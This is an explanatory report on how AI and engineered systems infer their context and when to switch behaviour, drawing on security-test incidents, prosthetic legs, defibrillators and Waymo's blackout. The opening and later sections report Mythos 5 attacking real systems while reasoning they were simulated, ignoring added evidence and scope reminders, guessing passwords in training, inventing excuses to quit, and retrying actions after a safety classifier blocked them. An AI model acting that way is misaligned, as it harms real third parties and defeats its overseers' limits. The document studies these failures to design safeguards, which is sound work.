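Some of the evidence is consistent with Mythos 5 being indifferent to whether its surroundings were real. It never systematically tested whether they were. In five places in its reasoning, it noted that the next step would work whether they were real or simulated, although none of those steps was harmful. AISI's clarifications also had no effect on its attack rate. But it did respond to Anthropic's unambiguous line, which a completely indifferent model would have ignored.

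In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 also did severe harm only when it described part or all of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In 76% of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but said that the people were bots or actors. This suggests that the model needed such a belief to continue, or at least that it tended to produce one when reasoning.

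Biased reasoning fits the results best, and both organisations favour this explanation. On this reading, the model was more likely to reach a conclusion if it allowed the model to finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this habit by rewarding completed tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic looked for a single cause in its training and found none.

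Biased reasoning need not be deliberate, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic's interpretability tools, which are designed to describe a model's internal activity in words, gave weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts about whether its surroundings were simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool described the model's internal activity as indicating something real. But this tool can produce made-up descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

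The replays have limits too. They usually begin with a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, so it may be continuing a pattern that it would not have started. The model can also sometimes notice signs that the internet is an imitation and its tool results are simulated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of AISI's replays, but it may have had suspicions that it did not write down.

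Both organisations also used language models to classify thousands of answers and actions, and people could check only some of the results. A classifier that is too strict or too lenient would distort the individual percentages but should affect comparisons between conditions less. The finding that added evidence did not change Mythos 5's behaviour is therefore more reliable than its exact attack rate.

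METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It has access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation yet.

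## How much evidence should a system wait for before it switches?

In the replays of the 2026 security tests, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers added evidence that its target was real. A system can also make the opposite mistake and change its behaviour in response to one misleading signal. Waiting for more evidence prevents many false switches but delays the correct ones. How long a system should wait depends on how quickly new evidence arrives, whether repeated signals share the same errors, and how much harm a delay would cause.

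### Adding up evidence

Suppose a delivery robot has to slow down in pedestrian zones. Ten times a second, a classifier checks the camera image and reports whether it shows a pedestrian zone. It reports "yes" in 80% of checks inside a zone and 20% of checks outside one. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of being in a zone by 4, and a "no" divides them by 4.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, does this calculation with logarithms, so that the system can add instead of multiplying. After each signal *x*, it updates a running total:

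new total = old total + ln( p(*x* | new context) / p(*x* | current context) )

The system switches when the total reaches an upper bound, decides to stay as it is when the total falls to a lower bound, and otherwise waits for another signal. If its designers accept a probability α of a false switch and β of a missed one, the bounds are approximately:

upper bound = ln( (1 − β) / α )

lower bound = ln( β / (1 − α) )

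With α and β both at 1%, the robot's bounds are 4.60 and −4.60. Each "yes" adds 1.39 to the total and each "no" subtracts 1.39. If the reports are yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, the total goes from 1.39 to 2.77, back to 1.39, then to 2.77, 4.16 and 5.55. The robot slows down after the sixth check because the total has passed 4.60.

Inside a zone, the robot would need 6.6 checks on average, while a majority vote over a fixed number of checks would need 13 to keep both error rates below 1%. The sequential test is faster because it stops early when the evidence is clear. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer signals on average.

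Reducing the permitted rate of false switches from 1% to 0.01% raises the average wait from 6.6 checks to 11.6. The increase is small because each additional "yes" multiplies the odds again.

These bounds leave out the base rate. To include it, engineers can start the total at the logarithm of the prior odds instead of zero. The total then equals the logarithm of the posterior odds, so the cost-based threshold from earlier can serve as the upper bound. If the robot is in a pedestrian zone once in 1,000 cases, the total starts at −6.9, and the robot needs five more "yes" reports than "no" reports to reach a posterior of 50%.

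### Detecting a change at an unknown time

Wald's test assumes that the context stays the same while the signals arrive. If a robot never stopped to decide, its running total would be about −830 after 1,000 checks on an ordinary road. If it then entered a pedestrian zone, it would need about 1,000 more checks to bring the total back to zero.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed it in 1954. In the version that uses likelihood ratios, the update is:

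new total = max( 0, old total + ln( p(*x* | new context) / p(*x* | current context) ) )

The system switches when the total reaches a bound *h*. In the following run, *h* is 4.60 and the robot enters the zone just before the sixth check.

| Check | Report | Ordinary running total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | No | −2.77 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | No | −2.77 | 0 |
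| 5 | No | −4.16 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | −2.77 | 1.39 |
| 7 | Yes | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| 8 | No | −2.77 | 1.39 |
| 9 | Yes | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| 10 | Yes | 0 | 4.16 |
| 11 | Yes | 1.39 | 5.55 |

CUSUM detects the change at the eleventh check, when the ordinary total has barely risen above zero.

Because CUSUM runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Engineers therefore choose *h* by comparing the average time between false alarms with the average delay in detecting a real change. With *h* at 4.60, the robot would slow down by mistake once every 560 checks on average, or about once a minute, and would detect a real zone after about 0.6 seconds. Raising *h* to 9.2 would reduce false alarms to about one an hour and increase the delay to 1.1 seconds.

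### When repeated checks repeat the same error

All these figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong report doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. With real sensors, this is often false. For example, a poster that looks like a crowd will mislead the robot's classifier for as long as it stays in view.

Suppose a system makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The system then raises an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, requiring three alarms in a row before switching reduces the rate to one false switch in roughly 3,000 years.

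Suppose the same share of checks is wrong, but each error has a 90% chance of persisting to the next check. An error then lasts ten checks on average, so the 3.6 wrong checks an hour form about 0.36 episodes. The chance that an episode reaches its third check is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The rule of three therefore removes only 19% of the episodes, and the system still switches wrongly about once every three and a half hours.

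Removing 99% of the episodes by repetition alone would require 45 alarms in a row, or about four and a half seconds. A second cue that was wrong in only one in 100 of these episodes would remove as many without the long wait. For the robot, this cue might be a map of pedestrian zones, which a poster can't alter.

Overlapping data can make repeated checks even less independent. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025) tested a classifier that infers what kind of surface a person with a prosthetic leg is walking on. At each step, the classifier took a majority vote over four stretches of sensor data. Each stretch lasted 200 milliseconds and began 30 milliseconds after the one before, so neighbouring stretches shared 170 milliseconds of data and one disturbance could affect all four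 votes.

Errors also cluster around real changes. *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation through A-Mode Sonomyography* (2022) tested classifiers that used ultrasound signals from leg muscles and found that 40% of errors began or ended within 100 milliseconds of a change of activity. Nearly all of those were disagreements about when the change happened. An error rate averaged over a whole walk would understate the risk when the system has to switch.

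### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

When an estimate hovers near a threshold, a system can switch back and forth between modes. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring stronger evidence to enter a mode than to stay in it. *Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Enables Walking, Stairs, Transitions* (Sullivan, Cowan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that uses hysteresis to detect whether a prosthetic foot is on the ground. The controller registers contact when the load rises above 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms, and loss of contact only when it falls below 80. With a single threshold of 100 newtons, a load that wavered between 95 and 105 could make the controller switch many times a second.

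Between the two thresholds, the mode depends on what happened earlier, so a system can get stuck in the wrong mode. Suppose a chat service restricts an account when the estimated probability that its owner is a minor exceeds 80%, and lifts the restrictions only when the estimate falls below 20%. A misleading conversation might raise the estimate for an adult to 85%. If later evidence brings it down to 50% but no further, the restrictions stay indefinitely, although an estimate of 50% would not have triggered them.

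A minimum dwell time makes a system stay in each mode for a set period after a switch. It limits switching even when the evidence swings between extremes, which hysteresis cannot do. For example, a loose sensor that alternated between 0 and 500 newtons would cross both of the leg's thresholds on every swing. With a dwell time of one second, the leg would switch at most once a second.

But a false switch then lasts for at least a second too, and the system can't respond to a real change in the meantime. Engineers could let very strong evidence end the period early, though a faulty sensor may also produce readings that look like such evidence.

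Rules about which modes can follow one another can also keep a system in the wrong mode. In Ahkami and colleagues' classifier, every change between stairs and ramps had to pass through level walking. The rule prevents implausible jumps, but a system that misses the end of a staircase can't recognise the next ramp until it has corrected the first mistake. The researchers recommend adding a way to reset the classifier after an error.

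### Evidence from powered prosthetic legs

A powered prosthetic leg uses motors to move the knee, the ankle or both, and it must move differently on level ground, stairs and ramps. With some legs, the wearer changes mode using a remote control or an extra body movement. This is cumbersome, so researchers have trained classifiers to infer the wearer's intention from muscle signals and motion sensors.

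Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang programmed errors into a powered prosthetic knee to find out which ones matter. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations wore it while the researchers varied the type of error, its length and when in the step it occurred. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) reports that wearers did not notice some errors, especially brief ones and those that occurred when their weight was off the leg. The errors that disturbed their balance involved a large change in the mechanical work done by the knee.

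The team proposed counting "critical errors" separately when judging a classifier. By this measure, a classifier with many harmless errors could be safer than one with a few errors at the wrong moment.

The same team then tested the timing of correct switches in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* (Zhang, Liu and Huang, 2015). Seven people walked between level ground and a ramp, wearing a harness in case they fell. The researchers changed the knee's mode at ten points over two strides and repeated each combination of timing and transition three times.

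For the able-bodied wearers, switching was safe from just before the prosthetic foot left the old surface until it landed on the new one. The window was much the same for the two amputees. Switching too early or too late made people unsteady, though all of them completed every transition without stopping. Wearers also reported some instability that did not show up in the measurements of their movement.

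This window gives a classifier time to gather evidence with little downside. Zhang and colleagues also suggest blocking mode changes during phases when they would disturb the wearer's balance. A false alarm in those phases would have no effect unless it lasted until switching was allowed again.

Simon and colleagues tried a fixed delay of 90 milliseconds in a powered leg with six modes, including standing, stairs and ramps. The delay made the classifier more accurate and largely did not affect the wearers. *There are unique kinematics during locomotor transitions* (2023) identifies the step from climbing stairs to level walking as a possible exception, because the ankle moves differently in that step than in ordinary climbing.

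A classifier can also use earlier data without waiting for new data. In experiments with powered legs, adding information from earlier in the step more than halved errors during steady walking without reducing accuracy during transitions.

Newer results show that the problem remains difficult outside carefully prepared data. Ahkami and colleagues tested a classifier with five people whose prosthetic legs attached directly to the bone. Its average error was 5.7% on recorded data and 11.6% in live use, when it had to detect each change within a set period. Individual averages ranged from 1.2% to 23%. The participants wore unpowered legs, so wrong predictions could not make them stumble.

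On average, the live system detected an upward ramp 0.8 seconds after the ideal moment and an upward staircase 1.1 seconds after it. A leg swings forward in about half a second, so a powered leg with these delays would probably miss the safe window that Zhang and colleagues found for ramps. The delay was partly because the classifier made decisions only when the heel touched the ground or the toe left it.

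Late switches are likely to be worse on stairs. Zhang and colleagues expected poor timing there to cause trips, but they could not test this because their prosthetic knee did not bend far enough. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* (2018) describes transition errors at the top of a staircase as potentially especially dangerous. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (2015), such risks are presumably why many commercial devices rely on manual switching.

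Even when nobody falls, poor recognition reduces the benefit of a powered leg. *Improving Amputee Endurance over Activities of Daily Living* (Best, Laubscher and colleagues) cites inaccurate classification as one reason earlier studies failed to show that powered legs improve endurance.

Sullivan and colleagues avoid the classification altogether. They point out that even the best classifiers, at 98% accuracy, make too many mistakes for someone who takes thousands of steps a day. At that accuracy, 3,000 separate decisions would include 60 errors.

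Their controller instead adjusts the force continuously. For example, the more the knee is bent when the foot lands, the more force the motor applies to straighten it. A wearer climbing stairs lands with a bent knee and gets a strong push, while someone on level ground lands with a nearly straight leg and gets only a slight one. Three amputees used the leg to walk on slopes and uneven ground, climb stairs, and sit down and stand up. All three had at least ten hours of experience with earlier versions, so the results don't show how well a new user would do.

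### Longer waits in implanted defibrillators

The strongest evidence that waiting can help comes from medicine. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms from the lower chambers with a shock or with rapid pacing, a series of small electrical pulses. It can mistake a less dangerous fast rhythm for one of these. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, compared three ways of programming the devices in 1,500 patients at risk of a fatal rhythm. The devices used fixed rules about heart rate and duration, not learned classifiers.

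| Setting | Wait before treatment, by heart rate in beats per minute | First inappropriate treatment, relative rate | Death, relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds at 170–199; 1 second at 200 or more | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 60 seconds at 170–199; 12 seconds at 200–249; 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Over an average of 1.4 years, both alternatives reduced inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. Both groups also had fewer deaths, but the reduction with the delayed setting was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for its relative death rate ran from 0.30 to 1.02, which narrowly included 1, the value for no effect. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

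The trial does not establish why fewer patients died. One possible reason is that shocks can themselves cause dangerous rhythms, as *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (2023) notes.

A longer wait also gives a dangerous rhythm time to stop without treatment. *State of the art of ICD programming* (2014) cites a trial in which 34% of fast rhythms in one group ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device took to charge. The device had identified these rhythms correctly, but a shock would have been unnecessary. Waiting can therefore prevent needless switches even when it doesn't improve the classification.

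Other trials counted heartbeats instead of seconds. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (2019) describes ADVANCE III, which compared a rule requiring 18 of 24 intervals between beats to be fast with one requiring 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the shorter rule takes at least 5.4 seconds to satisfy and the longer one at least 9. The longer rule reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients more likely to faint. Both rules allow some slower beats. A rule that required every beat to be fast would restart its count after each slower one.

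In another study, PREPARE, 9% of patients whose devices had longer detection times and less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of a control group. PREPARE was not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (2024) reports that combined analyses of the randomised trials found fewer deaths with longer detection times and no increase in fainting.

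These settings can still miss a rhythm that needs treatment. The same review cites patients who developed heart failure or liver failure from an undiagnosed, relatively slow abnormal rhythm. *Case report* (Schernthaner, Topf and colleagues, 2022) describes a 78-year-old whose device withheld treatment during a dangerous rhythm of 171 beats a minute. Doctors had set the device to check whether a fast rhythm began suddenly and stayed regular, so that it would not treat a different, irregular rhythm. An uneven sequence of beats at the start interfered with these checks, and the patient needed emergency treatment from outside the body.

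### When waiting is the wrong choice

A system that waits for more evidence keeps its current behaviour, so waiting is safe only if that behaviour does little harm in the meantime. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (2026) notes that during ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, the circulation generally fails without treatment. Waiting another minute for evidence would not help the patient. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking had a similar fault, because the car kept moving towards the pedestrian.

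Suppose a system is 50% sure that it should switch. A false switch causes 10 units of harm, and never switching when it should causes 30. Switching immediately has an expected harm of 5 units. If the system instead waits one second for a signal that is right 90% of the time in either context, then follows it, the expected harm from a wrong decision falls to 2 units. Waiting is therefore better if the delay itself adds less than 3 units of expected harm.

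If the one-second delay does 1 unit of harm when the context is present, the expected harm from waiting is about 2.5 units, so the system should wait. If the delay does 12 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 7.4 units, and the system should switch at once. The two choices are equally good when the delay does about 6.7 units of harm.

Waiting is also pointless if the next signal can't distinguish the two contexts, as when a phone has only motion data to tell drivers from passengers. If the errors persist, as in the example with the 90% chance, several more checks may add almost no information. The system then has to use a different cue or decide with the evidence it has.

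The right wait can depend on the mode and on the direction of the switch. A car that has stopped for a police officer can often wait safely before it moves again, but a similar wait before stopping would be unsafe. Similarly, MADIT-RIT's delayed setting waited a minute before treating the slowest heart rhythms it covered and 2.5 seconds before treating the fastest.

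## How can a system stay safe when its guess is wrong?

A system will sometimes guess its context wrong, however long it waits for evidence. Its designers can limit the harm by supplying the context as a verified fact, having the system choose actions that are acceptable in every plausible context, making it check or ask before irreversible steps, giving it a clear way to stop, or training it to behave the same way across contexts. All five methods have failed in practice or in experiments, so designers need to know when each is likely to help.

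### A worked decision

Suppose an agent in a security exercise thinks there is a 5% chance that its target is a real company's system. Attacking a real system would do 1,000 units of harm, while stopping needlessly would waste 10 units of work. The agent can also run a check that takes 1 unit of work and always gives the right answer, then stop or continue accordingly.

| Choice | Cost if the target is real (5%) | Cost if it is not (95%) | Expected cost |
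|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Check first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a check, continuing is better than stopping only if the probability that the target is real is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. The agent should stop even if it is 95% sure that the target is fake. If a check is available, checking is the best choice whenever the probability that the target is real is between 0.1% and 90%, so the agent needs only a rough estimate.

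Real checks are sometimes wrong. If the check gave the wrong answer 10% of the time in either context, following it would have an expected loss of about 7, still better than stopping. At 20%, the expected loss would be about 13, and the agent should stop without checking. A model's own investigation can be much less reliable. Anthropic's internal research model usually reached the wrong conclusion about its surroundings.

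### Supplying the context as a verified fact

A system doesn't have to guess its context if a reliable source supplies it. For example, an identity document can replace an estimate of a user's age. Mythos 5 likewise dropped its original plan only when it read an explicit statement that its target was real.

A system can be given false information about its situation, as when Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access but did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the claim misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

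Anthropic asks testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, with no internet connection. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes.

Even a true statement helps only if the system acts on it, and Mythos 5 often failed to do so in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues. AISI (2026) therefore holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

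### Choosing an action that is acceptable in every plausible context

A system can also rule out any action that would be unacceptable in one of the contexts it might be in, then choose the best remaining action. In the table, the worst outcomes are 1,000 for continuing, 10 for stopping and 1 for checking. If 1,000 is unacceptable, the system can rule out continuing without estimating a probability.

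Anthropic's research model could apply half of this rule. It recognised that a step would be wrong if the target was real, but then relied on its guess that the target was simulated. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

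Mythos 5 sometimes noted that a step would work in both contexts, but this is the wrong test, because an attack can succeed in both and be acceptable in only one.

The method depends on which contexts count as plausible. A system that considered every remote possibility would rule out almost every action, so its designers need a threshold for plausibility, though a rough one may be enough. Sometimes no action is acceptable in every plausible context. For example, a driverless car that stops when in doubt is usually safe, but not if it is blocking a fire engine.

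### Asking a person before a risky step

Waymo's cars had this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

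Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections waiting for them. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

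Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, where 829 of its cars operated between noon and 11 p.m. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so neither figure shows how often a car waited too long for a reply.

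Asking people for help works best when few systems need it at once. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute from driverless cars. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick reply. At 25, the queue grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request will take 15 minutes to answer. A power cut makes such an overload likely because it confuses many cars at the same time.

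CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that about 70 staff are on duty at any given time for Waymo's whole fleet, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. It also said that cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. If lost contact caused any of the delays, more staff would not have prevented those. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that companies need backup remote operations for such failures.

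Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car's request separately.

Waymo said it set up the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the context directly and should reduce the number of requests. This depends on someone marking the right area in time.

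A program can check far more actions than people can. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action that the user hasn't already allowed and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row, the user has to decide. Anthropic applied this classifier to the transcripts of its incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

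An automatic checker also has to infer the context, and it can make the same mistake as the system it is checking. One classifier would have blocked only 7% of a research model's actions, possibly because they looked like part of an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had been told to allow.

### Offering a clear way to stop

An agent may continue a doubtful task partly because it hasn't been told that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. In each task, a harmless but vague instruction could lead to damage, such as giving the wrong person access to a house. Another model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

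Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they lacked information or could not rule out harm raised it by 0.40, and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet responded most strongly. It quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

The small loss of helpfulness partly reflects low starting scores. Most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores could not fall far, and GPT-4o still lost 0.31. The researchers also used only tasks with a hidden risk. An agent that obeyed the instruction literally might abandon many ordinary tasks, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence.

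Anthropic tested a more specific exit in replays of the research model's run. New instructions let the model end the task with a command if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason but would face no penalty. In replays from the point where it discovered that its target had shut down, the model used the command every time within four turns. In replays from a later point, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it used the command only 40% of the time, even though it had ten turns.

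The model may have become more committed to continuing by then. Or the wording may have suited the first situation better, since a missing target is more plainly a failure of the environment than a suspicion that the internet is real. Either way, an exit seems most useful if the model learns of it before trouble starts and if the conditions for using it include doubts about the context. The exit command also has to work, which it did not in the Opus 4.6 incident.

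Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 of its limits. Shortly before a harmful action, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
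|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other two incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth showed the same pattern. A limit stated once at the start of a task of hundreds of turns may therefore have little effect by the time it matters. Software could repeat the limit just before each risky action, but the experiment used a single reminder, so it doesn't show whether a model would start to ignore repeated ones.

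An easy exit may also encourage a model to give up on tasks that are merely hard. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, 18.6% of the episodes it flagged involved an invented excuse to give up. Requiring a valid reason helps only if someone checks the reason. For systems such as cars, the exit must also lead somewhere safe, such as a parking space rather than the middle of an intersection.

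### Training the same behaviour across contexts

If a model behaves equally well in a simulation and on a real system, mistaking one for the other does no harm. Developers can encourage this by rewarding the same restraint in many settings, including ones the model recognises as artificial.

Some of Mythos 5's training worked against this. In certain tasks with simulated websites and applications, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model sometimes guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts, reasoning that nothing was real. It did this in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. The rate late in training was 0.022% for the later Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks.

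In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even after concluding that the environment was fake. Their restraint therefore depended less on their guess about the context, but that guess still mattered somewhat, since they did severe harm only after reaching that conclusion.

Training for restraint can make a model less useful. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that rewarded accepting failure and another without them, and its employees found the second much more usable. But the second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic now doubts that the tasks did much to make the model lazy.

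### Hiding the context from the model

A more radical proposal is to make it harder for a model to use information about whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, starts from a limit on how much a model's behaviour can depend on its context:

difference in expected harm ≤ *B* × √(2*I*)

Here *B* is the greatest harm an action can do, and *I* is the amount of information the model has about its context. If the model has none, it must behave the same way on average in both contexts. Because the limit depends on the square root of *I*, guaranteeing a difference of at most 10% of *B* requires an *I* of no more than 0.005. That is less than 1% of the 0.69 that corresponds to complete knowledge of the context when tests and real use are equally likely. The formula holds only if an action does equal harm in both contexts, but deleting a file usually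 does more harm on a real system than in a test.

Regime-blind fine-tuning attaches a small classifier to the model's final layer. The classifier learns to predict the context from the model's activations, while the model learns to do its task while making the classifier fail. A setting controls how strongly training suppresses information about the context in the activations.

Santos-Grueiro trained two small open models to misbehave in response to a cue, then tried the method on them. The cues were a user who believes the Earth is flat, a particular year and a debugging mode. The table shows the results as the pressure to hide the context increased.

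| Trained misbehaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a flat-Earth believer | Stopped only near the highest pressure | Stopped, then returned |
| Writing insecure code in a particular year | No effect | Stopped, then returned |
| Revealing a secret in debugging mode | Stopped at high pressure | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

The method worked at some setting in five of the six cases, and the models could usually still do their tasks. But increasing the pressure did not always make a model safer, and settings did not transfer from one model to another. When the misbehaviour returned in Llama, the model may have learned to represent the cue in another way.

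The model could still behave badly when the classifier failed. In the flat-Earth test, the classifier could no longer identify the context in Qwen at about half the maximum pressure, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the pressure was near the maximum. The information may have survived in a form that the classifier could not detect.

These results provide little evidence about whether the method would stop a model from recognising a test, because none of the cues was a sign of testing and each experiment measured misbehaviour with a fixed prompt. Signs of a test can be spread across a whole conversation. A sensitive task is itself a sign, and a model can't carry out the task without understanding what it is about.

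Santos-Grueiro accepts that hiding the context can reduce performance on tasks that legitimately depend on it. A model that ignored the year could not answer questions about current deadlines, and one that ignored debugging mode would be less useful to the engineers who switched it on. The same objection applies to any training for uniform behaviour. A security agent could not do authorised testing if it treated every target as a stranger's property, and it would be dangerous if it treated every target as an exercise.

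Developers can avoid much of this drawback by keeping only the limits on a system's actions the same in every context. For example, an agent could attack only the systems its operator had named, whether or not it thought the others were real. It would no longer have to decide whether the internet was a simulation, but it would still have to work out which systems the operator meant. Opus 4.7 failed to do this when a real company had the same name as its target.

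## How can wrong switches be found before release?

Developers can find many wrong switches before release by changing one cue at a time, searching automatically for cues nobody suspected, and replaying real conversations through the new model. A system that passes these tests may still fail occasionally, or in situations the tests did not include.

### Why average accuracy hides wrong switches

Changes of context are rare, so average accuracy can hide errors in detecting them, as it can for any rare context. *Track Xplorer* (2018), a paper on a tool for inspecting classifiers of body movement, gives the example of a classifier meant to detect people standing up from a chair. It missed one of the two such movements in a long recording but was still right more than 95% of the time, because most of the recording contained no such movement.

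The same thing happened with a powered leg. In *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, a classifier tested on recordings from one amputee had an error rate of 0.90% overall, 0.53% when the activity stayed the same and 3.75% when it changed. Changes accounted for 12% of the decisions but about half of the errors.

Several other measures show more than accuracy does:

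- The rate of false switches is their number per hour of operation or, for a chat service, per thousand conversations.
- The delay is the time between a change of context and the system's change of behaviour. In *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation*, it ranged from 1,262.5 milliseconds late to 662.5 milliseconds early, and an average would hide both extremes.
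- The time to recover is how long the system takes to return to the right behaviour after a wrong switch.
- The cost-weighted error multiplies each error by the harm it does and adds up the results.

Suppose two versions of the delivery robot are each in the wrong mode for 36 seconds an hour, so both are 99% accurate. Slowing down needlessly does 1 unit of harm a second, and driving at full speed among pedestrians does 20.

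| Per hour | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the wrong mode | 36 seconds | 36 seconds |
| False switches | 36, each lasting 1 second | None |
| Delay on entering a pedestrian zone | None | 12 seconds at each of three zones |
| Cost-weighted error | 36 | 720 |

The best measure depends on what the system does with its estimate. *TRACE* (2026), a study of activity recognition in smart homes, mainly uses the share of time labelled correctly, because a home monitor has to label every moment. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which concerns a robot that works beside a person, counts events instead. It treats splitting one action into several detections as a fairly minor error, since the robot still recognises the action. But if a system changed mode at each detection, the same error would make it switch repeatedly.

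### Changing one cue at a time

A paired-cue test keeps the task fixed and changes only a cue, to see whether behaviour changes. Suppose a developer suspects that a coding assistant refuses harmless requests if they mention money. The test has five steps:

1. Write 200 harmless programming requests and decide in advance what the assistant should do. Here it should always help.
2. Make two copies of each request that differ only in the cue. One asks for a function called "getPageList" and the other for "getInvoiceList".
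3. Add a third copy with another neutral name, such as "getPhotoList", to measure how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.
4. Send each copy in a new conversation, and hide the function names from whoever grades the answers.
5. Compare the answers pair by pair.

Suppose the assistant refuses both copies in 2 pairs, only the "invoice" copy in 20, and only the "page" copy in 2. The refusal rate is 11% for the "invoice" copies and 2% for the "page" copies. If the word made no difference, the 22 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

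An assistant that never refused anything would pass this test. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which the changed detail should change the answer, such as a request to read one's own invoices and a request to read a stranger's.

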